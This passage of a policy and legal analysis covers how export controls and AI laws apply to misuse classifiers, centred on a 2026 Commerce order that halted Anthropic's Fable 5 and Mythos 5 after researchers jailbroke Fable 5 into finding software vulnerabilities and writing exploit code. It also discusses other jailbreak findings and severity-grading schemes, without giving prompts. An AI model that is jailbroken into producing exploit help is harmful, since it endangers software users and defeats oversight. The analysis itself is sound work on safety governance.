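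The European Union would treat some of these people differently. Its Dual-Use Regulation (2021/821) defines export to include making technology available electronically to people outside the EU, which fits a chatbot's answer at least as well as the American wording does. The regulation has no general equivalent of the deemed export, so a Chinese student reading an answer in Berlin would usually not trigger a license requirement. Separate rules on technical assistance can apply to visitors from outside the EU when weapons are involved.

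The regulation also has a catch-all for unlisted items. An exporter that is aware of a forbidden end use, such as chemical weapons, must notify the national authority, which decides whether to require a license. The technology controls don't apply to information in the public domain or basic scientific research. Member states set their own penalties, so the consequences of a classifier's miss could vary by country.

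### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS changed its approach to cloud computing on November 19, 2026. Its new rule controls the advanced chips inside a data center according to who will use them remotely, but does not declare that remote computing is an export. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to bring remote access into line with existing controls on physical shipments.

An exporter needs a license if it has "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data center that provides significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.

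Splitting the work between several sites doesn't necessarily avoid the rule, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adds up the computing power of "linked data centers" that operate as a unified whole. A data center that buys chips for local customers also needs a license if it later starts selling enough capacity to a Chinese company. BIS says data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days to get one. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

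The same rule removed the only export control written specifically for AI model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) had created this control for certain advanced closed models. According to King & Spalding, it excluded models with public weights and closed models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. BIS had already announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, so the formal removal changed little in practice. The catch-all rules still apply to any item subject to the EAR.

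None of this decides whether a model's answer is an export. The number in the rule measures computing power, which a data center can add up from its own equipment, but there is no agreed way to measure how much controlled technology a model gives away. The rule does show that BIS is willing to narrow an old position that companies relied on, and Morrison Foerster warns that BIS makes "contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier data center arrangements. An AI developer should therefore probably not rest its whole defense on the 2009 and 2014 opinions.

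### Can a classifier's flag create knowledge?

A developer that can't be sure whether its model's answers are exports still has to decide what to do with its classifier's alerts. Under the catch-all rules and the rules on US persons, those alerts could be evidence of what the developer knew.

A single flag from a classifier is usually weak evidence of misuse. In the invented example from the first section, only 31% of flagged requests were misuse, which is hard to call a high probability. But the classifier's flag could easily count as a "red flag" under export rules, which only has to be suspicious enough to call for an inquiry.

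Repeated flags are another matter. Suppose that 1% of accounts belong to misusers, and that the same classifier, with its 90% catch rate and 2% false positive rate, scores two requests from each account. If its errors are independent, the probability that an account with two flags belongs to a misuser is

(0.01 × 0.9²) / (0.01 × 0.9² + 0.99 × 0.02²) = 95%

The errors won't be independent. A vaccine researcher may set off the classifier every day for the same innocent reason, so the true figure could be much lower. A developer is in a good position to make that argument if it has checked the researcher's credentials and recorded the explanation, but not if it has let the flags pile up without reviewing them.

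The flag must also bear on whether someone is making a weapon. A conversation in which the user describes the weapon is strong evidence of that, while a flag for advanced virology is only weak evidence. Developers that train classifiers to recognize intent as well as subject matter may therefore catch more misuse, but they may also create more damaging records when they fail to act.

It is less clear whether a company knows something that only its software has detected. BIS says an employee's knowledge can count as the company's, but a classifier isn't an employee. Export Law Blog, discussing a case against Amplifier Research, notes that the definition of knowledge doesn't settle when a company knows something, or whether it knows everything each of its employees knows.

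GW Thompson Law describes a case closer to an unread alert, in which BIS's charging letter relied on a tip-off from an outside source and did not address whether the exporter had read it. The firm questions whether that should be enough. A developer would find it harder to make that objection about its own classifier, because it built the system to produce these warnings and chose who would read them.

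Blocking the answer avoids much of this risk because the developer has refrained from the transaction, as BIS advises. An alert from a monitoring classifier comes too late to prevent the transaction, but it can still affect what the developer may do next, since the EAR also prohibit proceeding with a transaction while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. A developer that runs such a classifier needs enough reviewers to read the serious alerts before the same account makes another request.

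## What happened when the US government made a classifier fix part of restoring access?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models because of a flaw in one model's safeguards. Eighteen days later, after Anthropic had retrained a classifier, Commerce lifted its controls and let both models return, even though the new classifier still missed some attempts. No other case comes as close to a US regulator deciding whether a particular misuse classifier was good enough.

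### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on June 9. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with the large safety margin described earlier.

A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company had already tested Fable 5 with US officials and received their approval to deploy it, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The think tank CEPA says the UK also reviewed the model before release.

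On the evening of Friday, June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, ordering the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a license. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply. Bloomberg obtained the letter, and its account appears in News Times (2026).

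Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so within hours it suspended both models for everyone. Strict liability helps explain such a drastic response, because only a perfect check or no access at all would have ruled out violations. A system that recognized 99.9% of foreign users would still have let in 1,000 out of a million, and each admission could have violated the order.

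The order was also poorly suited to addressing a jailbreak, because Americans could have used the same technique and Lutnick's letter did not bar Anthropic from serving them.

### "Is informed" letters and the disputed legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells one company that it needs a license for a certain kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect at once, and BIS doesn't have to propose a rule and wait for public comments first (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

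Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, and has often followed them with public restrictions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the June 12 letter unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world.

Lutnick cited two legal provisions, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* The first, 15 CFR 744.22, concerns military-intelligence uses and users from listed countries, including China and Russia. The second, 50 USC 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the second power.

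Lutnick wrote that the models could reach military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. This concern fits the first provision, but it doesn't explain why a Canadian nurse needed a license. Harvard Law Review notes that Lutnick did not identify any military-intelligence use that the models made possible.

Lawyers disagree most about whether Commerce can control access to a running model at all. Rozenshtein finds the legal framework plausible on its face and distinguishes three things the order might have controlled:

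- The model's weights are the clearest case of controlled technology. But they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so a control on weights would affect some employees and almost no customers.
- The model's answers could count as controlled technology, as the previous section explains, for instance if they helped someone develop equipment for cyberattacks.
- Any remote use of the model could count as an export. Rozenshtein doubts this, since export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law fell short.

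Harvard Law Review is more skeptical. Under the export regulations, someone "releases" technology only by revealing it, and a Fable user sees the model's answers but never its weights, architecture or source code. Commerce might reply that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which Anthropic complains about. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from it. The comparison seems fairly strong to the extent that distillation, like this reverse engineering, is slow and incomplete.

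The theory about answers avoids this problem, since the user does receive the answer. However, Lutnick's letter named the two models, not a particular kind of answer. A ban on all foreign access also blocks far more than the dangerous answers, and Rozenshtein argues that Commerce could justify it only as a precaution, on the ground that Anthropic's safeguards were insufficient. On that view, whether the order was lawful depends partly on how well a classifier performs.

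In a June 18 letter to Lutnick, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the statute sets for emerging-technology controls. In the same letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), they requested the technical evaluations behind the order and the specific criteria for lifting it. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one for an "is informed" letter.

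A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government on June 23, arguing that access to a model is not a release. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which probably made a ruling on that question less likely.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. The researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

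David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the government's version. He said a "highly credible trusted partner" had demonstrated the jailbreak and the administration had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model. He said Anthropic refused, and he described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". Kessler later denied that a phone call had prompted the order and told the committee that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said that was the job of CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center.

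CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic initially described the finding as a potential narrow jailbreak for which it had only "verbal evidence". If so, the company may not have had enough information to reproduce the problem when the government wanted it fixed. That would make its refusal easier to understand, though it could still have withdrawn the model while it investigated.

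After reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government, Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks. Less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had reached only routine defensive work inside the safety margin.

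These tests weaken the government's case considerably. Lutnick feared that Chinese military intelligence would benefit, but a Chinese model could already do what the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to do. However, the tests cover only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and an official might reasonably worry about what else the same technique could unlock in a stronger model. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it had an obvious interest in that conclusion.

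Many outside experts sided with the company. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists, including security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter on June 14 asking the administration to lift the restrictions. The R Street Institute, a think tank that criticized the order, quotes a security researcher who reviewed the findings as saying that the Amazon team was "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI". This researcher's opinion probably deserves more weight than the letter, because few of the signatories are likely to have seen the findings.

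CNAS reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. That sounds worse than a narrow jailbreak of Fable 5, yet Commerce did not impose a similar order on GPT-5.5. The government could answer that a jailbreak of a more capable model is more dangerous even if it is narrower. The institute had also developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single-message conversations within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days.

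### The models return

Commerce first restored access to Mythos 5, the less protected model. In a June 26 letter, Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners to use it. The organizations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees no longer needed a license, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The controls on Fable 5 remained in place.

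This order of events makes sense if Commerce was relying on who the users were. It could approve a short list of organizations by name, much as a bank vets its business customers. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Commerce had to depend far more on the classifier.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls in a June 30 letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Exporting either model, including by deemed export, no longer required a license. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on July 1. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026), but such alignment is not a technical standard.

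By then, Anthropic had worked closely with the government to train a new classifier targeting the behavior in the Amazon report. Anthropic says that the classifier stops more than 99% of attempts to use the reported technique, and that anything the model reveals in the rest is too vague to help an attacker.

The 99% figure is a catch rate for one technique that Anthropic had trained the classifier to stop. It doesn't measure how often the classifier catches cyber misuse in general, or even jailbreaks that resemble Amazon's. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the number of attempts behind the figure or how much their wording varied.

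Even a 99% block rate may not stop someone who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

Real attempts are not independent, and a developer can suspend an account long before its hundredth try. Anthropic's description of the remaining answers also matters, because a bypass that yields nothing useful is harmless however often it works. Whether the fix is adequate therefore depends on how harmful those answers are, which the percentage doesn't measure.

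CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". This is good evidence for the classifier, since CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had ordered the shutdown. The finding also makes the order harder to explain. If the earlier safeguards were already that strong, it seems that either Commerce acted on a single bypass rather than the system's overall quality, or CAISI reached its view only after the order.

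Fable 5 also did well in a later independent test. The research organization FAR.AI measured what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It published the results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* on July 29, 2026. The safeguards of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the jailbreak attempts, but FAR.AI broke those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. The results came out after the retraining, so they don't show how the original classifier would have done.

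None of the reported terms of the withdrawal limited the extra false positives that the new classifier caused for programmers. A regulator worried about foreign military intelligence has little reason to care whether a programmer temporarily gets a weaker model, so a fix negotiated under an export order will tend to err toward blocking.

The terms Reuters saw in the June 30 letter concern Anthropic's conduct. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three commitments: to detect and address security risks proactively, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks its commitments or circumstances change.

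Anthropic published a longer set of promises. For models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give designated government partners early access to the model and its safeguards, and technical staff to help test them. It will notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards it builds in response so that others can test them. It also promised to provide computing power and dedicated teams for joint research, and to help develop a voluntary security standard for the industry.

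These promises resemble a compliance program more than a performance target. They would let the government find out about the next failure sooner, but they don't set a limit on how many failures are acceptable.

### Grading jailbreaks by severity

The government and Anthropic had no shared way to describe how bad the Amazon finding was. In July, Anthropic proposed one, a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) that it had worked on with its Glasswing partners. The model for it was the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the software industry uses to rate security flaws, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*

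The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores to get a provisional level.

| Axis | What it measures | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker models or public tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts, with severe consequences |
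| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns the known technique into a working attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

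Skill at hacking and skill at using language models count separately. A jailbreak might let a novice hacker do an expert's work but require great skill at prompting. It would then score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

Assessors may raise the provisional level but not lower it. They may raise it, for instance, if the jailbreak has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if the developer can't fix the jailbreak soon, or if an attacker could combine it with other known jailbreaks. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain gets CJS-0 without further scoring.

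Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0 because every scanner detects Log4Shell, even though the model would be doing the same thing.

A regulator could use such a scale to decide how to respond to a miss. It might ignore a CJS-0, require a fix within weeks for a CJS-2, and order a shutdown only for a CJS-4. This would be much more sensible than treating any bypass as proof that the safeguard had failed. OFAC does something similar when it varies penalties with the seriousness of the violation. Anthropic already promises to start mitigating the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity, and says it is creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels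 around the clock.

However, the scale probably would not have settled the dispute in June, because the two sides would have argued about the first axis, capability gain, where one judgment can end the assessment. The Amazon jailbreak had no capability gain and was a CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models was right, but it belonged much higher if Sacks was right about a cyber weapon.

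It therefore matters who scores jailbreaks. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency run a standing process to receive reported jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on models from across the industry and assess their severity. Its criteria overlap with Anthropic's but add "depth", meaning whether a jailbreak works only for one message, over a longer conversation, or while the model carries out a long task on its own. Within days, a government assessor with access to many models could have checked Anthropic's claim about weaker models, perhaps before Lutnick sent the letter.

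Reports also have to reach the assessor. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* describes how researchers have had to contact people they knew at AI companies to get their findings noticed. Anthropic now has an open channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks but keeps its program for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks closed. The article attributes the difference to outside pressure after the Fable 5 order, not to the severity of the risks.

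Another difficulty is that jailbreaks of Fable 5 are rated less severe on this scale whenever another company releases a more capable model with weak safeguards. That is reasonable for measuring the harm that one jailbreak adds, but as a legal standard it would let the least careful developer weaken the requirements for everyone else.

Most recently, in November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed a rating system for jailbreaks, also in the style of CVSS. It grades them by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). These criteria are close to three of the four CJS axes. A regulator could adopt an industry-wide scale more easily than one company's draft, although AI developers would still have written it.

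### What another developer could rely on

The Fable 5 case gives other developers some evidence that the government will accept an imperfect classifier. Commerce let the model return to the general public with a fix that, by Anthropic's account, did not block every attempt. William Reinsch, a former head of export controls at the Commerce Department, writes in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that "there is never a permanent, foolproof fix". Commerce may therefore have had little choice, since requiring a classifier that never missed would in effect have banned the model permanently.

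But a lawyer could not safely tell another developer that 99% is enough, because Anthropic published that number and Commerce has not announced it as a requirement. Lutnick's phrase "appropriate safeguards" applied to trusted partners using Mythos 5 and came with no test method or threshold. The House members asked for specific criteria, which a developer would need in order to plan.

An "is informed" letter also binds only the company that receives it, and withdrawing the letter gives no rights to anyone else. Even Anthropic has limited protection, because Commerce kept the power to reimpose the controls. A new jailbreak could lead to another order even if the classifier still blocked 99% of attempts to use the old jailbreak.

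Kessler expects the government to write more rules for releasing frontier models, but told the House committee that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security. For now, Kessler pointed developers to the voluntary process in the president's June executive order. According to S&P Global, Kessler also said companies now know that BIS can restrict the spread of their models if they don't follow that process. Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government before release, but the shutdown still followed three days later.

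## What do AI-specific laws require of misuse safeguards?

When the Commerce Department let Fable 5 return, it gave other developers no standard to build to. None of the main laws written specifically for advanced AI models sets a minimum catch rate or a maximum number of misses. The US laws mostly require a developer to describe its safeguards and then implement them as described. In the European Union, the regulator can also decide that the safeguards aren't good enough.

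| Instrument | Covers | Requirements for misuse safeguards | Performance level | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (in force) | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 training operations | Test the model adversarially and mitigate systemic risks | None | The European Commission's AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter (voluntary) | Developers that sign it | Use mitigations that withstand attacks such as jailbreaks | Each developer sets its own | Outside evaluators and the AI Office |
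| California's SB 53 (in force) | Models above 10^26 training operations; most duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Each developer sets its own | The state attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended (from January 1, 2027) | Much the same developers as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 | Each developer sets its own | A new state office and the attorney general |
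| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary for developers) | Models with advanced cyber capabilities | None | A classified threshold for capabilities, none for safeguards | The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies |
| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (voluntary) | Six companies | Run internal controls and have them audited | None reported | Internal teams, outside auditors and board committees |

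### Europe: "sufficiently robust"

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a very capable model to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". It does not mention classifiers and leaves the choice of method to the provider. A developer whose model could help someone make a pathogen has to reduce that risk, whether with a classifier, identity checks or something else.

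The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with Article 55. Those that don't sign have to convince the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. When the Code came out, Meta declined to sign and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

That chapter requires safety mitigations to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" and gives jailbreaking as an example. The possible mitigations it lists include limiting access to vetted users and monitoring and filtering a model's inputs and outputs, which is what misuse classifiers do. The red-teaming results from Cunningham and colleagues would be much more useful to a regulator applying this test than their refusal rates.

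The Code doesn't define "sufficiently" with a number. Each signatory defines measurable risk tiers, decides which risks it will accept, and may release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It must also leave a "safety margin" for uncertainty, including uncertainty about how well its mitigations work. (Anthropic uses the same term for the harmless requests it blocks on purpose.)

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* follows this structure closely, with chapters on identifying systemic risks, analyzing them and deciding whether to accept them. Its risk tiers cover cyber offense, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the same four risks that the Code singles out. The Code requires developers to define such tiers mainly by what a model can do, so a developer can have precise tiers without committing to how often its classifier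 must catch misuse.

Signatories give the AI Office a report on each model, and the Code usually also requires independent outside evaluators. The AI Office can demand documents and, if those aren't enough, test the model or appoint experts to do so. The Commission can require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and it has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026. The Commission could therefore find a classifier inadequate even if the provider had followed its own framework exactly. It's hard to predict how strictly the AI Office will interpret "sufficiently robust".

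### California and New York: the developer writes the standard

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, applies mitigations, reviews before release whether its mitigations are adequate, and uses third parties to assess them.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Expert-level help with a biological weapon is one of the listed causes. Like US export controls, the law exempts public information, so an answer doesn't count if someone could find substantially the same information elsewhere. Most fraud and minor hacking fall outside the law, although a misuse classifier may block them.

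Suppose a developer promises in its framework that a blocking classifier will screen every answer about pathogens. If the developer switches the classifier off for a week to save computing power, it has probably violated SB 53, even if nobody misused the model that week. But if the developer promises only "appropriate filtering", it might not violate the law even if its classifier misses half of all harmful requests.

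Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger. A jailbreak doesn't automatically count, because for misuse by a customer the law generally requires that a catastrophic risk has already caused harm. The Amazon researchers' finding about Fable 5 therefore probably would not have qualified.

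*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends this approach as a response to an "evidence dilemma". Early rules may entrench ineffective policies because AI changes so quickly, but waiting may leave the public exposed to serious risks. SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards, because they have most of the expertise, and requires them to disclose the evidence so that the government can check it. But Ziosi says California still needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models.

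California has passed two more laws that should help. According to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, SB 813 requires a state agency to designate, by January 1, 2028, "independent verification organizations" to assess the risks of new frontier models. AB 1405 requires a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. Until then, the state will depend heavily on what developers and the auditors they hire choose to measure.

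New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, had a stricter test. It would have barred a developer from releasing a model if doing so created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". A court applying that rule would have had to consider whether the safeguards were good enough. The amended act dropped the ban and largely copies SB 53.

New York's RAISE Act requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's. It also creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which enforces Part 504, New York's testing rule for banks' sanctions filters. The department therefore has more experience than most regulators in judging screening software that sometimes fails to catch what it should.

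### Keeping a promise and having a safeguard that works

SB 53 holds developers to their own promises, so a developer can break the law even though its safeguard is much better than that of a developer that complies. If a developer promises not to release a model unless its classifier catches 99% of harmful requests in tests, it breaks the law by releasing one whose classifier catches 97%. A developer that promises only "reasonable" filters does not break the law by running a classifier that catches 60%.

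A careful lawyer would therefore advise a developer to promise little. A document can go far toward satisfying these laws without guaranteeing safety. For example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a sample framework based mainly on the EU Code and partly on SB 53 (METR, 2025). METR warned that the sample might not fully comply with them, and said it did not believe that the sample "reduces risks to acceptable levels".

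A developer can also change what it promises. Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety framework, in 2023, and three new versions took effect between April 29 and July 8, 2026. Frequent revision may be sensible when models improve quickly. SB 53 allows it, but a developer must publish any material change to the framework the law requires, with a justification, within 30 days.

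Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece, criticizes the state transparency laws for leaving developers "grading their own homework". It supports a federal plan closer to a crash test, in which outsiders would test the models directly and CAISI, working with other agencies and experts, would set the acceptable level of risk. Under that plan, the developer that caught 97% would do better than the one that caught 60%.

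As a legal standard, promises have the practical advantage of being easier to check than effectiveness. An investigator can find out from records whether a developer ran the tests it promised, but measuring how much misuse the classifier missed is far harder, even for the developer. Brundage (2026) argues that people outside the leading AI companies have no dependable way to check those companies' claims about safety and security. A law based on effectiveness would need a way around this problem, or regulators would again rely on the developers' own figures.

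### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

The federal government has focused on what models can do. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA then decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

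The order sets no standard for misuse safeguards. A classifier doesn't change a model's underlying capabilities, so a developer can't avoid the designation by improving its classifier unless the agencies test the model with its safeguards on. The order's testing provisions also don't mention biology or chemistry, the original targets of Anthropic's classifiers.

Participation is voluntary, and the order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a law firm memo by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), points out that the order sets no penalty for staying out, but that a company that does so may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources. Such a company may also face more pressure than "voluntary" suggests, because export official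 Jeffrey Kessler has pointed out that BIS can restrict models whose developers don't follow the process.

Taking part gives a developer little legal protection, because the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. A developer could share its model for the full 30 days, satisfy everyone involved, and still receive a letter like the one that shut down Fable 5.

On August 3, an official confirmed that the administration had finished the voluntary framework but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House discussed it the next day with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The framework tests models' hacking capabilities, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. Only the participating companies could see the text,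 and Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller labs were unhappy. CBS News later reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the administration still had not released the framework.

Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objects that the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more broadly that people shouldn't have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith". There is good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train their models to do well on them, but this doesn't apply to the general criteria, such as whether the government tests a model with its safeguards on or off. A developer outside the process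 can't design a classifier to meet those criteria without seeing them.

### The Joint Commitment

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with President Trump to a short set of safety promises. Duball calls the document the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, while Mascellino (2026) calls it the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

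The document describes four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks.
- An internal team checks that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the process and receives reports from everyone involved.

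The Joint Commitment is more demanding on outside review than SB 53, which requires a developer to explain how it uses third parties but doesn't clearly require it to hire any. An auditor who takes the Joint Commitment seriously would have to test a misuse classifier as well as read the policy describing it. But the reported terms don't define "working", so an auditor who found a 10% miss rate would have no threshold for judging whether the classifier passed.

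The agreement also has no announced enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. It could still influence the law indirectly, because the companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks. If the six companies agreed on a way to test classifiers, developers in California would have to address it.

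### Proposals for stricter rules, and the case against them

Several people and groups have proposed that the government set the standard itself, but none of these proposals is law. The most detailed on safeguards is *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned document from November. Under it, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would work with national laboratories and defense, intelligence and health agencies to define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires. Within six months, they would publish the levels, which would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

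Federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants. They would have full access to the models and could test whether the safeguards matched the risk.

The proposed hazard levels might not set a maximum error rate. They are modeled partly on the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's biosafety levels, which specify the equipment and procedures a laboratory should use for a given pathogen but don't set a maximum number of infections. An AI hazard level might likewise require a blocking classifier, identity checks and regular red-teaming without specifying how many harmful requests may get through. The examiners would then have to judge whether the classifier was good enough, so their skill and independence would be very important.

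In November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei also called for evaluators inside AI companies. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes mandatory risk assessments and outside testing as well. Under the proposal, the government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Most of these measures concern model development, and they would address customers' misuse mainly through the risk assessments and outside tests.

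US senators have discussed a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). A developer with a fallible classifier could probably satisfy this duty if it had tested the classifier well and fixed the flaws it found. Americans for Responsible Innovation and a coalition of other groups want stricter rules. Their letter (ARI, 2026) urges the Senate to let the government set binding safety standards, require independent audits, and leave states free to go further.

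Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal law should replace state AI laws because a patchwork of rules is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". This worry is reasonable for a developer with one classifier serving the whole country. But the California and New York laws are currently similar enough that one framework could probably meet most of the requirements of both. The problem would get much worse if each state set its own catch rate or definition of misuse.

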